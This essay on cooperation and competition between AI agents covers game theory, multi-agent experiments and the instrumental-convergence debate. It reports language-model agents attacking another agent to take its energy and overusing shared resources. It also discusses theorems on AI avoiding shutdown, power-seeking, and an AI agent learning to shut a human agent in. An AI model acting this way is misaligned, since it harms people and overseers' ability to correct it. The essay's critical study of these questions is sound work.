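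A second game, Wolfpack, gave the opposite result for network size. Two wolves chase a prey animal, and when one touches it, every wolf nearby gets a reward. The reward is larger if both are there, since two wolves can better protect the carcass from scavengers. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when they could be farther away and still count as present. Some learned to find each other before hunting, while others found the prey first and waited for their partner. The larger networks cooperated more, because coordinating with a partner is harder to learn than hunting alone. So greater ability made conflict more likely in one game and less likely in the other, depending on which behaviour took more skill. These results come from tiny networks in simple games, but they are enough to disprove a general rule that more capable agents become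 more cooperative, or more aggressive.

Language models don't all respond to scarcity in the same way. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed two agents next to each other in a simulated world with no food. Each had 20 units of energy and could share it, or kill the other agent and take its energy. OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two of Google's Gemini models in 50%, while GPT-4.1 and two of Anthropic's Claude models never attacked. One of the Claude models shared its energy in 83% of trials. When the researchers added a sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%.

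All of these rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only about six trials per model, and the models are now well out of date. Still, the shortage was the same for every model, so it cannot alone explain differences this large. Scarcity can lead to organisation as well as attacks. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world in which language-model agents have limited resources and lifespans, the agents developed cooperative norms, divided labour and made attempts at government.

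### Changing the rewards in Pong

Gathering kept the rewards the same and changed the supply of apples. *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2015) instead used Pong, the early video game in which two players bat a ball back and forth, and changed only the reward for getting the ball past the other player.

A separate neural network controlled each paddle and learned from the images on the screen. A player always lost one point for missing the ball. The player who scored received an amount *ρ*, which the researchers set at nine values from +1 to −1. At +1 this is ordinary Pong, a zero-sum game. At −1 both players lose a point whenever the ball goes out, so their payoffs are identical and both do best if the rally never ends. Each pair trained for 12.5 million steps and then played ten games. These are the averages for six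 of the nine settings:

| Reward for scoring (*ρ*) | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per paddle hit | Frames before the next serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| +0.5 | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.5 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 654.7 | 0.01 | 393 |

With a reward of +1, the players served quickly and hit the ball at sharp angles, which made it harder to return. With a reward of −1, they sometimes moved to the top edge of the screen and sent the ball straight back and forth, which they could do indefinitely. They also learned not to serve, because no one can lose a point before the ball is in play. A serve after about 400 frames is what one would expect if the players served only through the random actions that the researchers built into their behaviour.

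Rally length alone is a poor measure of cooperation. Rallies were longer at +1 than at 0, probably because players who compete hard also become good at returning the ball. The averages at −0.75 and −1 also combine games that differed widely, because the players found the endless rally in some and not in others. The fall in wall bounces is better evidence, since a player who wants the other to return the ball has no reason to hit a difficult shot.

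In the team's own figures, the average rally grew from 6 hits to more than 400 when the reward went from −0.5 to −0.75. These figures don't support the claim in Robohub's *How friendly is your AI?*, written by members of the team, that the change from competition to cooperation is smooth.

The players' common interest began well before that jump. *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2017), the journal version of the study, points out that an endless rally is the best result for both players whenever the reward for scoring is below zero. But at −0.5, a player who expects the ball to go out sooner or later would rather lose half a point by scoring than a whole point by missing. Both players therefore kept trying to score and lost points that a better-coordinated pair would have saved.

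## Cooperation between systems with different goals

Systems can cooperate without sharing a goal, but each has to do better than it would without the other's contribution or restraint. A bee and a flower have no goal in common, yet each gets what it needs from the other. A common interest does not guarantee cooperation. When two Pong players lost half a point for scoring, both would have done best in an endless rally, but they kept trying to score.

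Some definitions of cooperation are stricter. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), which proposed cooperation as a research field within AI, describes problems of cooperation as those in which agents "seek ways to jointly improve their welfare". This description fits two negotiators better than a bee and a flower, neither of which is trying to benefit the other.

### Where the gains come from

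Systems with different goals may need the same thing to achieve them. Suppose a dairy and a sawmill share a private road. Potholes cost each business $4,000 a year in broken axles, and repairing the road would cost $6,000 a year. Neither would pay for the repairs alone, but if they split the bill, each saves $1,000. They cooperate because both need the road, though neither has any interest in what the other produces.

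Sometimes one system achieves another's goal by accident. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) describes a husband who wants to do carpentry in the garage and a wife who wants to drive to a baseball game. When she takes the car, which was parked in the garage, she clears the space he needs. This is one-sided help rather than cooperation, unless he also does something for her.

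Other goals require more than one agent. Carrying a heavy table takes two people, and any two who are strong enough can do it. Sometimes the partners also need different skills. For example, a honeyguide finds a bees' nest and people open it. The bird and the people want different parts of the nest, so they have less to fight over.

Trade can benefit both sides even if one of them is better at everything. The economist David Ricardo gave the standard example in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). It compares how many men would have to work for a year to make a shipment of cloth and a shipment of wine.

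| | Men needed for the cloth | Men needed for the wine |
|---|---|---|
| **England** | 100 | 120 |
| **Portugal** | 90 | 80 |

If England makes the cloth, Portugal makes the wine, and they trade, England gets its wine for the work of 100 men instead of 120, and Portugal gets its cloth for the work of 80 men instead of 90. Portugal imports the cloth even though it could make it with less labour than England. In the passage that the Future of Freedom Foundation reprints, Ricardo explains that Portugal gets more cloth by putting its capital into wine and trading than by moving some of it into making cloth.

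Economists call this comparative advantage because the gain depends on how much labour wine takes relative to cloth in each country. Wine takes 1.2 times as much labour as cloth in England, but only 0.89 times as much in Portugal. If Portugal could make the cloth with 67 men, the ratio would be about 1.2 in both countries, and no swap could save labour for both.

Partners can also help each other by leaving something undone. The two herders who shared a pasture would both get more milk if each kept three cows instead of four. All that either would contribute is the absence of a cow. (Two firms that both refrain from cutting prices cooperate in the same way, at their customers' expense.)

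AI agents have often failed to show this kind of restraint. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a test by Piatti and colleagues (2024) in which groups of language-model agents fished in a shared lake, grazed animals on a common pasture or managed industrial pollution. Even with the best of the 15 models tested, the resource survived only 54% of the time. In problems like these, when one agent starts to take too much, others often take more too.

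### Coordination and shared goals

Two systems with the same goal can still fail to achieve it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports an experiment with two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, in simulated traffic. The researchers trained one copy on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Both were meant to clear a path, but they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Either rule works if everybody follows it, so the trained pair had a coordination problem, in which success depends on making matching choices.

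Agents with the same preferences can usually solve a coordination problem by talking. One announces what it will do and the others follow, since nobody has a reason to lie or to do something else. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) therefore treats a fully shared goal as a particularly easy case that avoids the harder problems. Coordination can still be difficult when there is no time to talk, as may happen when an ambulance is approaching.

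Two agents have the same goal only if they rank every outcome the same way. Two runners who both want to win a race have different goals, because each wants herself to win and only one can. Two footballers on the same team come closer to this because they win or lose together, but each may also want to be the one who scores the winning goal.

Unlike the drivers, the herders don't have to match each other's choices, because each gains if the other keeps three cows, however many she keeps herself. Talking is also less useful to them. A herder who announces that she will keep three cows still gets more milk by keeping four, and her neighbour knows it.

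### Comparing a deal with being alone

Whether two systems benefit from a deal depends on what they would have had without it. Zlotkin and Rosenschein compare each agent's best deal with two alternatives, one in which the agents fail to agree and nothing happens, and one in which the agent pursues its goal alone in the world. These comparisons give four types of encounter.

| Encounter | Deal compared with no deal | Deal compared with being alone |
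|---|---|---|
| Symmetric cooperative | Better for both | Better for both |
| Symmetric compromise | Better for both | Worse for both |
| Non-symmetric | Better for both | Better for one, worse for the other |
| Conflict | No deal is acceptable to both | Does not apply |

Their examples involve two agents that move blocks between numbered slots on a table. Each agent can hold one block at a time, and it costs 1 to pick up a block or put one down. Suppose slot 1 holds a white block, slot 2 holds a black one, and slot 3 is empty. Agent 1 wants the white block alone in slot 2, and Agent 2 wants the black block alone in slot 1. If Agent 1 were alone, it would have to move the black block to slot 3 and then the white one to slot 2, at a cost of 4. The same is true of Agent 2 with the colours reversed. Together, each can pick up one block and put it down in the other slot, at a cost of only 2 each.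 This is a symmetric cooperative encounter, because each agent is better off with the other there than alone.

Now suppose there are also two grey blocks in slot 3. Agent 1 wants the white block in slot 2, on top of another block. Agent 2 wants the black block in slot 1, also on top of another block. If either agent were alone, it could put its block on top of the other coloured block, at a cost of 2. But each plan uses the other agent's block as a base, so to satisfy both agents, they have to move a grey block into each slot and put the coloured blocks on top. That means picking up and putting down all four blocks, at a total cost of 8.

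One agent holds up a coloured block, which takes 2 units of work, while the other rearranges the rest, which takes 6. Zlotkin and Rosenschein define the worth of a goal as the most work an agent is willing to do to achieve it. If the worth is 3 for Agent 1 and 6 for Agent 2, the two goals are worth 9 together, 1 more than the work required. The agents can share this gain equally by drawing lots for the roles, with Agent 1 having a 7 in 8 chance of the easier one.

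| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of its goal | 3 | 6 |
| Gain if it were alone (worth − 2) | 1 | 4 |
| Average cost under the deal | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Gain under the deal | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gain without a deal | 0 | 0 |

Both agents gain from the deal, although each would be better off if the other weren't there. It still counts as cooperation, because the definition takes the other's presence as given. Many everyday arrangements are compromises of this kind. Two drivers who meet at a crossroads would both prefer an empty road, but taking turns is better than crashing. Each of the warehouse robots that needed 8 and 5 hours of charging would likewise have done better with the charger to itself.

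The zeros in the last row depend on the assumption that nothing moves until the agents agree. If Agent 2 could put its block where it wanted and leave, it would gain 4 and have no reason to make the deal. Agent 1 could then gain only by threatening to undo Agent 2's work.

In another of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples, a couple who share one car may have a non-symmetric encounter. The husband drives his wife to her workplace before going on to his own. He wouldn't make this detour if he lived alone, while she may be glad of the lift.

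A conflict can arise because the agents' goals are incompatible, for example if one wants the white block on top of the black one and the other wants the reverse. Compatible goals can also lead to a conflict if achieving both costs more than they are worth together. If Agent 2's goal in the compromise were worth 4 instead of 6, the two goals would be worth 7 together, but achieving them would cost 8.

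Even in a conflict, agents can cooperate on part of the work. Suppose they disagree about where one block should go, but both need a certain stack of two blocks turned upside down. Each agent's whole goal is worth 12 and would cost 10 to achieve alone. If they toss a coin at the start to decide who gets its way, each can expect to gain half of 2, which is 1. If they first turn the stack over together, at a cost of 2 each, the winner of the toss has only one block left to move, at a cost of 2:

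$$\tfrac{1}{2}(12 - 2) - 2 = 3$$

(Zlotkin and Rosenschein give the answer as 4, which leaves out the cost that the loser has already paid.)

They also found that agents may prefer such a gamble when a deal could satisfy both of them completely. In a larger example, the full deal requires an average of 24 units of work from each agent for a goal worth 26, a gain of 2. If the agents do only the shared part of the work and then toss a coin, each can expect to gain 4, because they avoid the large amount of work needed to make their goals compatible. The loser gets nothing for its work, so this appeals only to agents that care about their average gain and can tolerate the risk.

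The theory makes the strong assumptions that the agents can all do the same tasks at the same cost, that they keep their promises, and that one negotiation has no effect on the next. It also assumes that they can't pay each other, whereas the cooperative-competitive value depends on payments.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma, once and repeatedly

Without binding promises, two systems can fail to obtain a gain that both know is available. This is easier to see in the herders' table if we subtract 15 litres from every payoff, which doesn't change anyone's preferences.

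| | Other keeps 3 cows | Other keeps 4 cows |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps 3 cows** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Keeps 4 cows** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

These are the payoffs of a standard Prisoner's Dilemma, where keeping three cows is cooperating and keeping four is defecting. If the herders choose only once, both defect and each gets a payoff of 1 instead of 3.

Now suppose they choose again every summer. Let the discount factor *δ* be the value of a litre next summer relative to a litre now. It is lower if the herders are impatient, or if there may not be a next summer. Each herder cooperates until either one defects, and then both defect forever. Game theorists call this strategy "grim trigger".

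A herder who always cooperates gets 3 every summer, which is worth

$$3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\delta}$$

If she defects now, she gets 5 this summer and 1 in every later summer:

$$5 + \delta + \delta^2 + \dots = 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

Cooperating is at least as good if

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*δ*, so

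$$\delta \ge 0.5$$

A herder who defects gains 2 once and loses 2 every summer afterwards. At a discount factor of 0.5, these later losses add up to exactly 2. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) gives the same condition in rescaled form. The threat to retaliate is also believable, because once the other herder is defecting every summer, a herder who went back to three cows would only hurt herself.

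The argument only works if the herders don't know which summer will be the last. If they knew, they would both defect in that summer, because neither could retaliate later. They would then have nothing to lose by defecting in the summer before, and so on back to the first.

Repetition makes cooperation possible, but doesn't guarantee it. Two herders who each expect the other to defect will both keep four cows every summer, and neither can do better by changing alone. *Evolution via imitation among like-minded individuals* (2013) describes the resulting game as a coordination game in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. So herders who meet repeatedly have a problem like the two drivers', except that one stable outcome is much better than the other.

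A herder who is unsure what the other will do must also consider the risk of cooperating alone. Suppose the other herder either follows grim trigger or always defects. The next table shows how likely the other herder must be to follow grim trigger for the first herder to do better by following it too.

| Discount factor | Probability needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 6% |

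At the threshold of 0.5, a herder should cooperate only if she is certain that the other will too. She can be less certain as the future matters more.

Experiments support this. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers in which 2,415 people played Prisoner's Dilemmas for money. In the repeated games, a random draw after each round decided whether the pair would play another, so the chance of continuing served as the discount factor. People played a series of games, so they had time to learn. The table shows how many cooperated in the first round when grim trigger could sustain cooperation and when it could not.

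| | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation sustainable** | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| **Cooperation not sustainable** | 34% | 14% | 17% |

People learned from experience mostly to stop cooperating where it didn't benefit them. Where cooperation was sustainable, about half still defected. Cooperation reached 63% by the fifteenth game when the chance of continuing was high enough to make cooperating the better choice against a partner equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect. With the herders' payoffs, this would require a discount factor of at least 0.6. But some groups that met this condition also cooperated very little, so the theory explains the general pattern better than it predicts any one group's behavior.

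Two programs that reason alike might cooperate even if they meet only once. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an argument that Douglas Hofstadter called "superrationality". An agent that faces a near-copy of itself can expect the copy to make the same choice, so it can expect a payoff of 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. Critics reply that the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's, and that defecting gives it a higher payoff whatever the copy does. Philosophers still disagree about which reasoning is right. The question is more practical for AI agents than for people, because many AI agents run on the same model.

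### Obstacles to agreement

Partners who agree that a deal would help them both can still disagree about how to share the gain. In Ricardo's example, England gains as long as it gives less than 1.2 shipments of cloth for a shipment of wine, and Portugal gains as long as it receives more than 0.89. Every rate in between is better for both than no trade, but England prefers a low rate and Portugal a high one. If England refuses to give more than 0.95 and Portugal refuses to accept less than 1.1, they don't trade and neither gains.

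A rule for dividing gains can prevent such a stalemate if both sides accept it beforehand. Zlotkin and Rosenschein use one from the mathematician John Nash, which picks the deal with the highest product of the two sides' gains, so their block-moving agents received 0.5 each. The rule gives the same result whether a party counts its gains in dollars or cents. Zlotkin and Rosenschein suggest that the agents' designers agree on such a rule before the agents meet.

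However, under this rule an agent's average cost is higher if its goal is worth more to it. Agent 2 could therefore gain by claiming that its goal is worth 5.5 instead of 6. The apparent gain to be shared would then be only 0.5, and agent 2's average cost would fall from 5.5 to 5.25. But if agent 1 also understates its goal's worth, claiming 2 instead of 3, the two claims add up to 7.5. This is less than the cost of the work, so there is no deal, even though both agents would have gained from one.

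Private information can also prevent a deal when only one side has it. Suppose borrowing her neighbour's tractor for a day is worth $100 to a farmer. Lending it costs him either $20 or $70, with equal chances, and only he knows which. He accepts any offer that covers his cost. If she offers $70, he is sure to accept and she gains $30. If she offers $20, she gains $80 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $40. She does better by offering $20, but he refuses if his cost is $70, even though any price between $70 and $100 would have helped them both. He could tell her that his cost is $70, but he would have a reason to say so even if it were $20.

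The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) describes the same trade-off between states in a dispute. A state that offers more is more likely to avoid a war, but it keeps less for itself. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out that agents with almost identical ultimate goals can have a mixed-motive interaction if they have different information.

Agreements can also fail when a party will later have a reason to break them. In the block-moving compromise, Agent 1 has a 1 in 8 chance of drawing the role that takes 6 units of effort, for a goal worth only 3 to it. If it does, it would rather break the agreement. Agent 2 can foresee this, so the lottery works only if something holds Agent 1 to its promise.

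AI agents may be able to make more credible promises than people can, for example by letting others inspect how they work. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, many results on such methods are still theoretical. The ability to commit has a drawback, because an agent that can bind itself to keep a promise can also bind itself to carry out a threat.

### Deutsch's crude law

According to Deutsch's "crude law of social relations", two parties that begin to cooperate will tend to continue, because the typical effects of cooperation, such as trust, also help to cause it. Competition tends to continue for the same reason. Coleman calls this a reinforcing feedback loop.

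Deutsch believed he was probably the first psychologist to use the Prisoner's Dilemma in research. He and his students used it and other games to vary one condition at a time, including whether players could communicate, whether they had weapons or could make threats, how large the conflict was, and how similar they thought their opinions were. He writes that they chose these conditions largely by intuition, and that he only slowly saw a pattern in the results. The law therefore began as a summary of existing findings, which support it less strongly than a successful prediction would. Coleman reports that later research and mathematical models have supported the law.

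Grim trigger has a similar effect without any feelings. Two herders who follow it and start with three cows each will keep three. If either adds a fourth even once, perhaps by mistake, both will keep four from then on. Cooperation and defection both tend to continue because each herder's choice depends on what happened before. The same can happen with programs that respond to each other's past actions.

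People may also carry cooperative habits into new relationships. *Human cooperation*, a review of experiments and field studies, argues that people often cooperate with anonymous strangers they will never meet again because they are applying habits they learned where cooperation was likely to be rewarded. This argument supports the law only indirectly, since Deutsch's claim was mainly about what happens within a relationship.

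Deutsch himself thought the law needed improvement because it relies on surface similarities. Threats are typical of competition, but a threat's effect depends on how the other person understands it. Someone who threatens to take a friend's car keys if he has another drink is unlikely to start a feud. Predicting a threat's effect requires knowing when people take it as hostile, which the law doesn't cover.

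In Dal Bó and Fréchette's data, where repetition could not sustain cooperation, a third of people cooperated in their first game, but by the seventh the rate had fallen to 14%. Cooperation also tends to collapse near the end of a game when players know which round will be last.

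## Whether unrelated goals lead to competition

The two warehouse robots had different deliveries to make, but they competed when there was too little charging time for both. Some AI researchers argue that nearly any two capable systems would end up competing, because nearly every goal is easier to achieve with more energy, money, space or time. If they are right, a powerful AI could compete with people even if its goals had nothing to do with theirs.

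### The argument step by step

1. Resources and options, such as energy, money and freedom of movement, help with most terminal goals.
2. A capable system will notice this and try to get them.
3. Many of them are rival, and there isn't enough for every system to have all it can use.
4. Capable systems will therefore compete, even if their terminal goals are unrelated.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro was one of the first to argue, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), that an AI with a harmless goal can still do harm, because advanced systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

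Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any terminal goal. We therefore can't expect intelligent systems to pursue the same things for their own sake, but we may still be able to predict what they will pursue as a means to their goals, an idea known as instrumental convergence. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists time, space, matter and free energy among the resources that could serve almost any goal.

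Each step can fail. A system may leave a useful resource alone because taking it would conflict with something else the system values. Useful things may also be non-rival, like the robots' floor plan, or plentiful enough for everyone.

Systems can compete even when they share a terminal goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later text on Omohundro's website, considers a system that copies itself. Each copy would usually still want to preserve itself, because it is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. For the same reason, two builders who want the same house might each hoard bricks in case the other fails to finish it.

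### Measuring how useful a position is

Testing the argument requires a measure of how useful a situation is to a system whose goal we don't know. Harris suggests imagining that you will later have a goal but don't know what it will be. You would probably save money, make friends and learn things, because these would help whether you wanted to be a janitor or the President of the United States.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, turned this idea into a quantity called POWER. It is the reward an agent can attain from a given situation, averaged over many possible goals:

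$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

Here *s* is the agent's situation and *R* is one possible goal, written as a reward for each situation. $V_R(s)$ is the total reward the agent collects from *s* onwards if it acts as well as possible, with later rewards discounted by *δ*, as in the herders' repeated game. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent gets that reward just for being in *s*. $\mathbb{E}_R$ is the average over goals, and the fraction in front converts a total into a reward per step. An agent that could get a reward of 1 at every later step, whatever its goal, would have a POWER of 1.

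POWER is easy to calculate for an agent that cares only about its next step. Suppose the reward in each cell of a grid is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can move to only one cell can expect a reward of 1/2. With two cells to choose from, it can expect 2/3, and with three, 3/4. In general, the best of *k* random rewards averages *k*/(*k* + 1), so POWER increases with the number of cells the agent can choose from.

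On a three-by-three grid, Harris found that POWER was highest in the centre and lowest in the corners. In a maze, short-sighted agents had about equally high POWER at every junction, but far-sighted agents' POWER was concentrated near the middle, where every cell was at most seven steps away. Harris thought this hinted that far-sighted agents would compete more, since they would all value the same few places.

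### Two agents on a grid

In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and Suo (2022) describe experiments with two agents on one grid. Agent H represents a human and agent A a powerful AI. H learns first, while A moves at random, so H treats A as part of its surroundings. The researchers then hold H's behaviour fixed and let A learn the best response to it. They repeat this for many pairs of randomly chosen goals and average the results across goals for each combination of the agents' positions.

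This order reflects the assumption that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that their behaviour would seem fixed. It also changes H's POWER from the best that H can attain to what H attains by keeping its old behaviour after A has adapted. A's POWER is still the best that A can attain.

When the two agents always had the same goal, their POWERs were equal in every combination of positions. H's POWER was slightly higher when A was in the centre and H was in a corner (0.921) than when their positions were reversed (0.914). Because A shared H's goal and had learned more, H gained more from A's freedom than from its own.

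The researchers then drew each agent's goal independently, so the correlation between their rewards was zero. But on the three-by-three grid the correlation between their POWERs was about −0.5, meaning that positions that were good for A tended to be bad for H. H had the most POWER when it was in the centre and A was in a corner, while A's POWER hardly depended on where H was. Harris and Suo call this result "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

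They also mixed the two conditions to find how much agreement would remove the conflict. The correlation between POWERs reached zero when the correlation between rewards was about 0.2. In that mixture, the agents had identical goals in about a fifth of the pairs and independent goals in the rest. The threshold depends strongly on how the goals are mixed, so it isn't a general estimate of how much agreement people and an AI would need.

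In a maze of 31 cells, the agents again had independent goals. At first they could share a cell and pass through each other. The researchers then forbade this, so that one agent could block the other's way. The table shows the correlations between the agents' POWERs.

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| **Short-sighted (*δ* = 0.1)** | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| **Far-sighted (*δ* = 0.99)** | −0.32 | −0.45 |

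Blocking reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents because both had fewer options when side by side, which gave them a common interest in keeping apart. In one comparison, H stayed in the same place while A stood either next to it in a corridor or at a junction farther away. When the agents could pass through each other, H's POWER was 0.680 with A beside it and 0.653 with A at the junction. When they could block each other, the figures were 0.640 and 0.651, so H was better off with A at the junction.

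For far-sighted agents, blocking increased the conflict. A's POWER was highest when H was in a dead-end corridor and A was two steps from being able to shut H in. Signs of this appeared fairly abruptly, and only when *δ* was above about 0.9.

The left-hand column doesn't support Harris's hint that far-sighted agents would compete more. When the agents could pass through each other, conflict was weaker between far-sighted agents.

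### Independent goals and goals about separate things

In these experiments, the agents' "independent" goals were statistically unrelated, but each agent's rewards depended on where the other stood. Harris and Suo explain in a footnote that they drew a reward for every combination of the two agents' positions. When A moved one cell, H faced a completely new set of rewards even if it stayed where it was, so the design ruled out indifference.

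Two people who share a car radio may have independent tastes in music, meaning that knowing one's favourite station wouldn't help anyone guess the other's. They will still often disagree about what to play, because the radio can play only one station at a time. If each listens to their own music on headphones, the disagreement disappears, though their tastes are just as independent as before.

A corridor of three cells is small enough that the same difference can be calculated exactly. Suppose H and A care only about the next step and can pass through each other. Each can stay put or move to a neighbouring cell, so an agent has two options at an end and three in the middle. As in the experiments, each agent has a random reward between 0 and 1 for every combination of positions.

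A has learned how H behaves, so it can predict where H will go next and choose the best of its two or three options. A's POWER is therefore 2/3 at an end and 3/4 in the middle, wherever H is. H learned while A moved at random, so it can only compare its moves by their average reward over all the cells A might enter. These averages are closer together when A can reach more cells, so H gains less by choosing the best one. The table gives H's POWER first.

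| | A at an end | A in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| **H at an end** | 0.62, 0.67 | 0.59, 0.75 |
| **H in the middle** | 0.68, 0.67 | 0.64, 0.75 |

When A moves from an end to the middle, its own POWER rises and H's falls. Over all nine combinations of positions, the correlation between the two agents' POWER is −0.42, close to the values on the larger grids. The agents don't use anything up and can't block each other. The conflict arises only because H's goals depend on where A is and H can't predict where A will go.

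Now suppose each agent's reward depends only on its own position, with everything else unchanged.

| | A at an end | A in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| **H at an end** | 0.67, 0.67 | 0.67, 0.75 |
| **H in the middle** | 0.75, 0.67 | 0.75, 0.75 |

The correlation is now exactly zero. This also holds for larger grids and far-sighted agents, as long as they can pass through each other. H's POWER is then some function *f* of its own position *h*, and A's is some function *g* of its own position *a*. Because every position of H occurs equally often with every position of A, the average of the product equals the product of the averages:

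$$\text{covariance} = \mathbb{E}[f(h)\,g(a)] - \mathbb{E}[f(h)]\,\mathbb{E}[g(a)] = 0$$

Both agents still value the middle more than the ends, so their instrumental goals have converged as before. They don't compete for the middle because it has room for both.

The shared concern probably also explains the trap in the maze. If A cared only about its own position, it would gain little by shutting H into a dead end, except to keep H out of its way.

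The experiments therefore show that independent preferences about one shared world can produce conflict, but they do not show that goals about separate things do. How much this matters for AI depends on what an AI would care about. Someone who expects a powerful AI to have preferences about how the whole world is arranged could argue that a shared grid is the right model, because people also care about much of that world. Separate goals are a better model for an agent that only keeps one firm's accounts.

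Goals about separate things can still conflict if they need the same resources. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, describes a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which an agent can move resources between separate regions of the universe. In their simplest case, each region contains bits. The agent gains one unit of energy by ruining a good bit in any region, and can spend one unit to turn a ruined bit back into a good one.

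Suppose people live in a region with five good bits, and the agent's favourite region has five spent ones. The agent gives each good bit a weight of 1 in its own region and *w* in the people's region. When it ruins one of the people's bits, it loses *w* and gains energy worth 1 in its own region. If *w* is less than 1, it ruins all five. The foundry would have bought a cheap filter if it had cared even slightly about the laundry, but this agent will leave the people's region alone only if it cares about that region as much as its own.

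Thorstad finds the result for an agent with no concern at all plausible but unsurprising, and compares it to how he treats coffee beans. He adds that people who design such an agent could give their own region a high weight, so that the agent brings resources to them. This is a good answer for a system that serves the people it affects, but it is less reassuring when systems have different owners, because a company has no obvious reason to give a competitor's region a high weight.

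### The limits of the experiments

Harris and Suo describe their results as examples that prove the effect can occur, not as a systematic study. They ran hundreds of experiments but describe only a handful in detail. They drew all rewards uniformly at random between 0 and 1, whereas real rewards are often zero almost everywhere and very large in a few places. Early tests suggested that the results depend on how A behaves while H is learning.

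They also warn that correlation is a poor measure of how well two agents' goals agree. Suppose A values 100 outcomes from 1 (worst) to 100 (best), and H agrees except that it gives A's favourite a 0. The correlation is 0.94, but if A can choose the outcome, it will pick the one H values least.

H's failure to adapt also matters. Harris and Suo think their set-up suits an AI that far outpaces people, but not opponents of similar ability, such as two equal chess players. In the three-cell corridor, the agent that learned less recently is the one harmed. If H learned again while A's behaviour stayed fixed, H's POWER would depend only on its own options. The conflict would remain, but A would be the one to lose when H had more options.

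The obvious extension is to let both agents keep adapting until they reach a Nash equilibrium. The agents' POWER would then depend on which equilibrium the researcher picked, because a game can have several with different payoffs.

### From useful to pursued

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the argument moves too quickly from what would help a system to what the system will do. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He separates three claims that others often run together:

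- Some things would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would pursue those things.
- They would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded.

Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe need the last claim, and Thorstad thinks the usual arguments establish much less. But competition can occur even if that claim is false. Thorstad counts his own salary as a modest form of power, and two people who apply for the same job compete for its salary even if neither would rob a bank. His objection therefore mostly doesn't apply to ordinary competition between systems with unrelated goals.

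It is more damaging to the theorems that supporters use to argue that AI systems will seek power. Turner and colleagues prove that, in a certain sense, keeping options open is better for most goals. For example, suppose a patient agent can either shut down permanently or settle in one of three other states, and we assign the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 to these four states in every possible order. Shutdown has the highest reward in only 6 of the 24 orders, so the agent avoids it in the other 18.

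Thorstad points out that this concerns shutdown, not what the agent does to others. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment".

He also doubts that counting states is a sound method. His example is Dreamland, a place an agent can never leave but where it can move freely among many harmless states, such as counting different sheep. If we replace the shutdown state with seven Dreamland states and give all ten states different rewards, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in seven out of ten possible orderings. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would go there and stay, so a safe alternative to shutdown would be easy to provide. A defender could reply that an intelligent agent would regard all seven states as much the same. But then we can learn little about Dreamland by counting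 states, and it is hard to see why we could learn more about shutdown that way.

An agent also acts on its actual values, not on rearranged versions of them. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of rearranging his values among these options would favour a crime, but that gives us no reason to expect one, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random. Thorstad thinks the same is true of AI systems that learn from large amounts of human writing.

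His evidence for this is weaker than his argument. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused to give everyone tumours to speed up research. This shows that a language model needn't take an instruction absurdly literally, but what a chatbot says it would do is a poor guide to what an agent does when it can gain by taking something.

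Thorstad also discusses an agent that learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful. In new surroundings it kept chopping as fast as possible and cleared the forest. He thinks such failures are less likely in more capable systems with broader training. That may be right for obvious mistakes like this, but a system can understand how its actions affect others and still give those effects little weight.

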